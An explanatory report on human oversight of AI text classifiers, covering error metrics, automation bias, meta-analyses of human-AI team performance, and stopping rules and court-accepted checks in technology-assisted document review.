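# Human oversight of AI text classifiers in high-stakes decisions: accuracy, bias and agreement with human judgement

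## Text classifiers and the places a person can hold in their decisions

A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a piece of text to a category or gives it a score. Employers now use classifiers to sort CVs, testing agencies to score exam essays, platforms to find posts that break their rules, and researchers to pick the relevant papers out of thousands of search results. A wrong label can deny somebody a job interview or lower their grade, and a classifier that misses a threat of violence can leave it unread. Organisations therefore often have a person check, correct or overrule the program at some point in the process, which is called human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. By that standard, the value of having a person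 sign off on decisions depends on which of the classifier's mistakes reach that person and what they can do about them.

### What goes in and what comes out

A text classifier gives a text a label from a fixed list, such as "harmful" or "harmless", or a grade from 1 to 6. It often adds a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Somebody chooses a threshold, the score at which the organisation treats a case differently, for example by removing a post. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also removes more harmless ones.

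The older kind of classifier learns from labelled examples. People read thousands of texts and label each one under a written policy, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a classifier of the newer kind, points out that the policy itself never enters the program. Training recovers the rule from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If the policy changes, the developers have to train the classifier again.

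A prompted large language model takes a policy in plain words and the text to be classified, and returns a label, sometimes with a written chain of reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing a paragraph. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its prompted model, which is also slow and costly to run over everything on a platform. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might concern, say, self-harm, and runs the slower model only on that content. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) puts the difference in cost and speed between prompted models and trained classifiers at one to two orders of magnitude, based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on standard tasks such as sorting film reviews and news stories.

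That paper makes two other points that matter more for oversight. A trained classifier gives a probability for every label, and engineers can check those probabilities against results and correct them, whereas a language model accessed through a provider's interface often returns only a label, or a likelihood figure that engineers cannot compare across versions. The provider can also update the model, so the same text may get a different label next month even if the organisation using it has changed nothing.

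The written reasoning will sometimes help a human reviewer. But OpenAI's technical report on the same model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. A reviewer who reads only the explanation may therefore apply a rule that is not in the policy.

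### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 messages pass through a classifier and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 300, of which 80 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 300, or 27%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 220 of 9,900, or 2.2%. Despite this low rate, nearly three in four flags are false, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

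Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Here it is 80 plus 9,680 out of 10,000, or 97.6%. When the target is this rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare it is, so a classifier that flags nothing gets 9,900 labels right and scores 99%.

All four figures depend on a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Other people usually supplied that label, and they may disagree. Andersen's survey of the field, *Why Do We Need Domain-Experts for End-to-End Text Classification?*, notes that even experts disagree about what is hate speech and that some borderline texts have no objective answer. Researchers measure such disagreement with statistics like Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

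### Five places for a person

*From Automation to Collaboration* (Samu, Seum and Islam, 2026) distinguishes the stages at which people can take part in a language system: building the data, training, evaluation, and monitoring after release. A finer division is more useful for decisions about individual texts. A person can label the training data, approve every decision, decide only the cases the system refers to them, check a sample of decisions afterwards, or hear appeals.

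Labellers influence more decisions than people in any other role. If a labeller habitually marks a harmless dialect word as abusive, that error can carry into every later decision. A labeller who notices that the policy has no category for sarcastic threats can have the gap fixed before it causes harm. But labelling cannot catch individual mistakes once the classifier is in use, and it becomes less valuable over time because, as Andersen points out, the texts being classified drift away from those in the training data. With a prompted model, the equivalent work is writing the policy and labelling a test set to try it on.

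A person who approves every decision can in principle catch any mistake, but this arrangement takes the most work because it saves so little reading. Approving only the flags takes less work but can correct only false alarms. If a reviewer who never errs checks the 300 flagged messages, all 220 false alarms are removed and precision rises to 100%. Recall stays at 80%, because the reviewer never sees the 20 messages the classifier missed.

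Routing means that the classifier decides some cases, usually those with a high confidence score, and sends the rest to people. People then spend their time on the cases most likely to be wrong, provided that the score tracks the chance of a mistake. If the classifier labels a threat a joke with 99% confidence, no person reviews it. Andersen holds that classifiers cannot detect their own failures and so need a separate estimate of uncertainty. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, counts reliable handover to humans among the myths about automated decisions.

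Sample checks usually come after the decisions have taken effect. An auditor who reads a few hundred texts can estimate error rates or notice that performance has declined since last year. A sample can also reveal unequal treatment of groups, which Gaube and colleagues say should be monitored across many decisions, since a single case seldom reveals it. Rare harms require a large sample. In the example, a random sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain about one harmful message on average, and none roughly a third of the time.

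Appeals rely on the person affected to find the mistake. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act involves qualified staff in content moderation at this stage, after a first decision that may be wholly automated (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Unlike the other arrangements, an appeal can include the writer's account of what the text meant. Yet people appeal only if they know about a decision and have the energy to fight it, and they mostly contest false positives. A job applicant may never learn that a program ranked the CV. The sender of a threat that the classifier missed has no reason to complain, though the target may complain if the threat arrives.

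### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents describe these arrangements in a few phrases. A human in the loop makes, approves or corrects individual decisions. A human on the loop monitors a system that decides by itself, and can step in. If nobody does either, humans are out of the loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test that settles most cases, which is to ask whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. If it would, and the person can only intervene, the person is on the loop. A mandatory sign-off therefore counts as in the loop however routine it has become, while a ten-minute window for a veto counts as on the loop, though the two may look much alike on the reviewer's screen.

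A person who approves every decision is in the loop by this test. With routing, people are in the loop for the cases they receive and out of it for the others, unless somebody also watches those. Sample checks are a delayed form of being on the loop. For Baum and Laux, they change how the system behaves in future but not decisions already made. Appeals fit the scheme badly because the person can reverse an individual decision, but only after it has taken effect. Labelling the first batch of training data falls outside the scheme because the definitions cover a system in operation.

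Machine-learning researchers also call labelling "human in the loop", which is one reason the phrase causes confusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The European Commission's expert group on AI added another meaning. Its 2019 guidelines, summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. By that definition, a person who could have intervened but never did was still in the loop, whereas Baum and Laux would describe that person as "on the loop".

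The distinction matters in practice because organisations expect to move from one arrangement to the other. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a person in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to having a person on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

### Being present and being in control

*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to all the terms that place a human in, on or beside a loop, because they tell the reader little about who controls what. The paper separates an information loop, which keeps a person aware of what is happening, from a control loop, which lets the person change it. A dashboard, for example, can provide an information loop without a control loop.

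Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to reduce risk, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default.

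A person's ability to check and correct text labels depends largely on information, time and authority. A reviewer who sees one flagged sentence without the surrounding conversation lacks the information to tell a threat from a quotation. A reviewer with five seconds per case can do little more than glance at the label. A reviewer who needs a manager's consent for every override (a decision to depart from the classifier's label) will probably make few of them. Wagner et al. (2025) raise similar questions and also consider liability.

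Oversight that fails on these points can be worse than none, because someone is then responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call the result a "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest the system take the blame for its failures. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidance under which a company cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement.

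### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

A reviewer with information, time and authority may still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads people to act on bad advice, as when a moderator removes a harmless post because the program flagged it, and to overlook a problem because the program did not flag it. Sterz and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate output.

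The remedy for one problem can make the other worse, so it matters which one a team of reviewers has, and the override rate alone is not enough to tell. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would overturn 220 of the 300 labels in the flagged pile, or 73%, but only one in 485 in the unflagged pile. An override rate of 5% would therefore be too low for the flagged pile and too high for the unflagged one.

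Reading 484 harmless messages to find a harmful one resembles the work that Bainbridge (1983) described in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including watching for rare faults. Vigilance research had already found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". When a fault does occur, handling it takes more skill than normal operation, but the operator's skill has faded from disuse.

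Bainbridge also argued that monitoring the computer can be impossible in principle. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the human has no sound basis for judging which decisions to accept.

The points about attention and practice apply fairly well to text. An examiner who receives only the unusual essays may gradually forget what an ordinary one looks like. The point about the impossible task applies less well, because a reader can read the message and form a view, whereas a plant operator cannot rework the computer's decisions in real time. For many kinds of text, human judgement is also the standard against which engineers score the classifier. But the reader's view is of little use as a check unless it is formed independently, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of anchoring, the tendency to agree with a system's decision when it appears before one's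 own.

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The equivalent for text is to have reviewers regularly label ordinary cases with the classifier's answer hidden, which takes up some of the time the classifier saved.

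## Fake hotel reviews: does a person with a classifier beat the better of the two?

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested how well people could spot fake reviews of Chicago hotels with and without a classifier's help. Half of the reviews were by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The classifier alone labelled 73% of the reviews correctly, and people alone labelled 55% correctly, barely better than guessing. The classifier's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points to 69%, but an organisation that wanted the most accurate labels would still have done better to use the classifier alone.

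In the same experiment with photographs of birds, people working with the classifier did outperform the better of the two. The classifier alone was again right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, but together they were right 90% of the time.

The original paper gives 56% for people working alone on the reviews and shows their other averages on reviews and birds only in a chart. The figures of 55%, 69%, 81% and 90% come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the study with about a hundred other experiments.

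### How the experiment worked

The participants were 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each labelled 30 items, which were hotel reviews, birds or satellite images. A third worked alone. Another third saw the AI's label next to each item. The rest saw the label and, on ten of the items, a sentence giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Cabrera and colleagues call these sentences behaviour descriptions.

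The researchers made up the AI's labels instead of using a real classifier, so that every participant would see the same number of mistakes. The labels were correct for 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, but for only 2 of 5 reviews under 50 words and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks. Overall, 22 of 30 labels (73%) were correct, although the researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

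The 69% for reviews and the 90% for birds seem to come from the group that saw behaviour descriptions. On reviews, the 95% confidence interval for this group's advantage over people working alone was 6 to 22 points. Its midpoint, 14 points, equals the gap between 55% and 69%. The interval for birds, 0 to 16 points, fits the 90% about as well. The label alone brought no significant overall improvement on any of the three tasks.

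A participant who believed the descriptions could have beaten the 69% without reading any reviews. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its label wherever the stated accuracy was below half gets 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The descriptions mostly made people follow the AI more on the ordinary reviews. On the ten reviews that came with a warning, participants who saw the descriptions did not do measurably better than anyone else. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the label even when they knew it was probably wrong.

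The bird task shows automation bias on a small scale. The AI kept confusing two kinds of woodpecker, and people who saw only its label did worse on those birds than people who saw no label. They could tell the birds apart but trusted the AI. Accuracy recovered when people also saw the descriptions. On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time by themselves and the AI made no significant difference, so being better than the classifier does not guarantee a gain from using it.

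### A hundred experiments together

Each group had about 25 people, so no single result here is very precise. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better on average than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better on average than either the person or the AI alone. The hotel review task shows augmentation without synergy, and the bird task shows both.

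Because the experiments measured different things, the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual participants' scores lie from the average), with a small correction for bias in small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 means an improvement of 6.4 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

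| Comparison | Number of effect sizes | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | 0.64 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | -0.23 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Synergy, people better alone | 121 | 0.46 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | 249 | -0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair also did worse on average in decision tasks, such as choosing a label. It did better in creation tasks, such as writing a text, but that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

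Synergy varied widely between experiments. Its I², an estimate of how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, was 97.7%. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat both of its members in 140, or 44%. The average synergy of -0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system. The categories closest to text classification don't give a clear forecast either. Synergy was -0.53 for tasks with a yes-or-no answer and -0.17 for tasks based on text, and the second figure was not significantly different from zero.

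Many designers have tried to improve these results by showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence score. Synergy was -0.25 with explanations and -0.21 without them. It was -0.12 with confidence scores and -0.29 without them. Neither difference was significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on such displays. The confidence result applies to scores shown to a person who then decides, not to routing, where the score determines who decides.

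In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. The results therefore apply mainly to the first arrangement, mostly on tasks that researchers had set up themselves, with AI from before mid-2023. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy.

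### The same result with newer models

In the 2024 analysis, synergy rose from -0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, as one might expect with better models. The upward trend did not continue when the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI only. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was -0.35, with a confidence interval for synergy from -0.52 to -0.18.

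AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. A model from another company then checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of those made after full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature can be used to test whether AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

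Two results differ from those of 2024. Explanations were associated with more augmentation, though the paper reports no such link for synergy. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers treat them as ideas for new trials.

### Are weak judges also bad at deferring?

To explain the split between 0.46 and -0.54, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, while people who are worse at the task choose badly and bring the result below what the AI would have achieved alone.

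The hotel and bird figures allow a rough check if we assume that people and the classifier make mistakes independently. On the reviews, both would be right 40% of the time and exactly one would be right 48% of the time. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of the cases where the two disagreed, whereas always siding with the classifier would have been right in 69% of those cases. On the birds, by the same calculation, people chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. This fits the explanation, although independence is doubtful because the made-up AI erred on lookalike birds that people may also find hard.

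Stubbornness alone could explain the losses. If people decide last and tend to keep their own answers, they will do worse than a classifier that is better than they are, but lose nothing when the classifier is worse. But stubbornness cannot make a team better than both its members, so the 0.46 requires some skill in choosing between their answers.

Skill at working with AI overlaps with skill at the task itself, but the two are not the same. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated them separately, using data on 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. At least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with AI could not be predicted from how well they worked alone. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew did better with it, but no better by themselves.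 So the explanation holds in part, but some weak judges are good at using AI and some strong ones are not.

The same study found synergy where the meta-analysis would predict a loss. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and together they did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received a label with an explanation from an AI and could not reply. In two of its three tasks, people judged the sentiment of texts. There the teams also beat both the person and the AI alone on average, but they did worse than people working alone on every item that the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement that they would have gained by always choosing the better of the two answers.

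A reviewer who sees a classifier's label is usually in the second situation. Letting the reviewer question the system might help, but the next experiments found that this takes time and does not always work.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss difficult yes-or-no style questions with a language model. The results were similar to those for the hotel reviews. People alone scored 55%, the model 75%, and people who had consulted it 71%. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and the researchers chose questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer. This may be why conversation worked less well here than in Riedl and Weidmann's data, since someone who knows a little maths can check a step in a calculation, but a layperson has little basis for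 questioning a confident claim about Lojban.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not raise their accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis it did help them on questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They saw the AI's answer before they began and knew it was usually, but not always, right. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who confirmed one detail of the AI's argument may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who stood to earn $15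 for every correct answer.

The researchers also gave half of the freelancers a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The list did not help, and in the first wave those who had it did worse. A small comparison group of ten people did the research without any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer early may lower a good researcher's score.

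The most direct evidence that bad AI advice can mislead professionals comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reviews the trials. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations, some of them systematically biased. The biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

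Trials that used the AI's advice as it came, right or wrong, show the same pattern as the meta-analyses. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 alone did well. A second trial from the same group found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and had no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested giving doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI had no automatic advantage over the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and a harm from AI advice.

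### Showing what the first label missed

If a bare label invites people to agree with it, they may do better with something they can check against the text. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to produce short pieces of evidence that an earlier judgement has probably overlooked. They define the value of such evidence as

value = (accuracy of the best possible decision given the earlier label and the evidence) − (accuracy of the best possible decision given the earlier label alone).

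Under this definition, a cue that predicts the right answer has no value if the earlier label already reflects it. The training rewards the model only for evidence that appears in the text and adds information to that label.

In a preregistered experiment, whose analysis the researchers had fixed in advance, 232 people judged whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven with each kind of help, and saw an earlier label for each one.

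| Help in addition to the earlier label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0 to 53.9% |
| Another model's bare prediction | 48.2% | 43.8 to 52.3% |
| Cues chosen without regard to the earlier label | 48.0% | 44.0 to 51.9% |
| Evidence that the earlier label had missed | 60.9% | 56.7 to 65.1% |

The bare prediction was, in theory, the most informative kind of help, but it did not improve people's accuracy. Participants who saw it had two unexplained verdicts and little basis for choosing between them. The third row shows that a short list of cues helped only if the evidence in it concerned what the first judgement had left out.

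The evidence in this experiment gave participants a reason to reconsider, which makes it different from the explanations that made no difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, which can make that answer more persuasive whether or not it is right.

The result may not hold for classifiers. The earlier label came from a group of human annotators, Asian millennial women with a college degree, and the correct answer was the majority vote of all annotators. Accuracy without extra help was no better than guessing, so these were hard or contested conversations. The 11-point gain is relative to people working without that help, which leaves open whether people with the evidence would beat a good classifier deciding alone. Still, this is one of the few cases in which changing what reviewers see on the screen produced a large improvement in a text task.

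### Rare mistakes and better models

Most of these studies count every mistake equally. A referee for the 2024 meta-analysis objected to this in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that we keep people involved in high-stakes settings because we worry about rare failures in unusual cases, and that average accuracy does not capture how well people prevent those failures. The published paper acknowledges that even if AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth having if they reduce rare but very harmful errors.

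That is a serious argument for human oversight, but it needs evidence that people catch those errors. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the model's own answer was wrong in 192 of 768 cases. Participants answered 72 of those 192 correctly (38%), although in 20 of the 72 the model had itself supported the right answer during the conversation. Participants' average accuracy of 71% implies that they also gave wrong answers in about 103 of the 576 cases that the model had got right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

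Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If all mistakes are equally bad, the people made things worse, but their involvement was worthwhile if each of the model's mistakes does twice as much harm as each one they introduced. For a classifier that detects threats, missing one may be far worse than a false alarm, so a team with lower accuracy could still be the safer choice. Errors made up a quarter of all answers in this study, and participants knew to expect some. Rare failures may be harder to spot, and we can learn little from experiments with frequent errors about how reviewers would do when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

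As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews and fewer will resemble the birds. Suppose again that mistakes are independent, and that the task is a yes-or-no one. When a person who is right 55% of the time disagrees with a classifier that is right 73% of the time, the person is right in 31% of the disagreements. If the classifier improves to 95%, that falls to 6%. Even a person who is right 81% of the time would then be right in only 18% of them. As the classifier improves, an override is more likely to be a mistake, and a reviewer needs a better reason to make one.

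Recchia and colleagues looked again at an earlier experiment in which people with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more. Reviewers may keep the advantage for longer when the model lacks local knowledge, such as what a phrase means in a particular chat group.

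These findings weaken the case for having people give a second opinion on every item when a classifier is better on average, but they don't rule out other roles for people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and classifiers the parts of the task that each does better, and routing is one way to do that.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers and classifier work better together than either does alone by scoring the classifier, the reviewers and the combination on the same texts, counting the most serious mistakes separately. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro says that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. On the hotel reviews, an organisation that only compared reviewers with and without the classifier would see the 14-point gain but miss the four-point loss relative to the classifier alone.

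## Medical studies and court documents: finding every relevant text

Systematic reviewers in medicine and lawyers in large disputes search big collections in which a single missed document can matter. They use a classifier to set the reading order, then judge relevance themselves, rather than using the classifier for a second opinion.

A systematic review collects every study on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, under rules the reviewers set in advance. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) explain in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that most clinical guidelines are based on such reviews, and that reviewers may screen tens of thousands of search results to find the few studies that qualify. They read titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the studies that remain. Lawyers face a similar task when each side in a case has to hand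 over the relevant documents, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States.

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite estimates of 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract and 7 minutes to screen a full text. At that rate, two people who each screen 10,000 abstracts need 300 hours in total. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used an automation tool, most often for screening. The biggest barrier to using these tools was that people didn't know how well a given tool performed.

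### Reading from the top of the list

The usual method is a cycle:

1. People label a first batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A classifier learns from those labels and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. People read from the top of the list and label what they read.
4. The classifier learns from the new labels as well and ranks the remaining documents again.
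5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a stopping rule ends the search, and nobody reads what is left.

Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, and medical reviewers often call it priority screening. If a collection of 10,000 documents contains 200 relevant ones, people who read 2,000 in random order will find about 40. With a good ranking, they might find 184.

Retraining helps because the first batch seldom contains every kind of relevant document. If it contains only trials in adults, the classifier may rank trials in children low. Once a reader labels one of these relevant, retraining moves similar trials up the list. A study that shares little vocabulary with the other relevant ones can stay near the bottom even after retraining.

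A person gives the final label to every document ranked near the top, so a false alarm wastes only the minute it takes to read the abstract. The serious mistakes are relevant documents ranked below the point where people stop reading.

### When to stop

A search's recall remains uncertain until someone has read every document, because the total number of relevant ones is unknown until then. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* therefore recommends that reviewers who stop early state how confident they are of having reached a given recall.

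Many stopping rules in use cannot provide that. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* describes teams that stop after a fixed time, after a fixed share of the documents, or after a run of irrelevant ones. Suppose that 80 of 8,000 unread documents are relevant and that the ranking no longer separates them from the rest. The chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%, so a team that stops after 50 irrelevant documents in a row would probably stop there and miss all 80.

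*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) instead uses a hypothesis test to decide when to stop screening. The screening team assumes that recall is still below its target, say 95%, and stops only when the results of its recent reading would be very unlikely if that were true.

Even the more careful rules have a mixed record. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* simulated 15 stopping methods on 81 real data sets. Almost all of them either could not be relied on to stop without missing relevant records or saved less work than they could have. Only one reliably met its recall target, and it tended to stop late. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. Of these, 57 did not say what stopping rule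 they had used, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations.

Some researchers question whether recall is the right target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop screening when the documents already read contain enough information for a decision. On a standard set of reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and most conclusions matched those drawn from all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further and bases the stopping point on its expected value for the decision the search will inform. These approaches make sense when another trial would hardly change an average, but they suit lawsuits less well because one email can contradict everything else in the file.

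### Checking the discarded documents

A team can check whether it stopped too early by reading a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose the reviewers have read 2,000 of 10,000 documents and found 184 relevant ones. They then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the 8,000 unread and find 2 relevant ones.

estimated number missed = 8,000 × 2/1,000 = 16

estimated recall = 184/(184 + 16) = 92%

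But this estimate is based on only two relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the unread pile runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, so the team may have missed as few as 2 or as many as 58. Recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, so a team aiming for 95% can't tell whether it reached its target.

If the sample had contained no relevant documents, recall could still have been as low as about 86%. Reading half of the unread pile and finding 8 relevant documents would narrow the interval to roughly 87% to 95%, but the team would then have read 6,000 of the 10,000 documents. The team would probably find more relevant documents by spending the same hours reading further down the ranking than by reading a random sample, but it would have no estimate of how many remain.

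Whoever reads the sample also has to label it correctly, and the readers who made the first decisions may repeat their own mistakes.

### What courts have accepted

The best-known comparison with reading everything comes from law. In 2011, lawyer Maura Grossman and computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared people who used software with people who read without it, on five tasks from a 2009 research competition that involved searching emails from the energy company Enron. Those using software achieved an average recall of 77% and precision of 85%, compared with 59% and 32% for those without it. The people using software had to read only about 2% of the documents.

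Grossman and Cormack picked two of the strongest teams in the competition, so their figures reflect skilled use of the method. One team retrained a classifier as it read, while the other wrote detailed search rules. A senior lawyer settled the labels that teams contested, which may have favoured teams that were good at contesting them. Still, the study undermined the assumption that lawyers who read every page find nearly every relevant document.

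Courts began to accept the method soon afterwards. A federal judge in New York approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), and in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) he treated it as settled that a party may choose to use it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) he declined to force it on a party that preferred another method. The English High Court approved it in *Pyrrho v. MWB* the same year. A party may therefore choose the method, and the dispute is then about how it will show that its search was good enough.

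A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an American case about chicken price-fixing, provides for a check on both the classifier and the human reviewers. An expert labels a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded unread. The expert does not know which group each document came from, and so cannot skim the excluded ones on the assumption that they are irrelevant. The check would work equally well for a prompted language model, because it does not depend on how the software chose which documents to exclude.

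### How many studies people miss

Medical reviewers have measured their own mistakes more often than lawyers have. In a randomised trial with 280 screeners, one person reading abstracts missed 13.4% of the relevant studies. Pairs, who kept a study if either reader wanted it, missed 2.5%, so the second reader caught most of what the first one missed. If their mistakes had been fully independent, pairs would have missed 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%). Pairs also kept more of the irrelevant abstracts for full reading, 31% compared with 21% for single readers.

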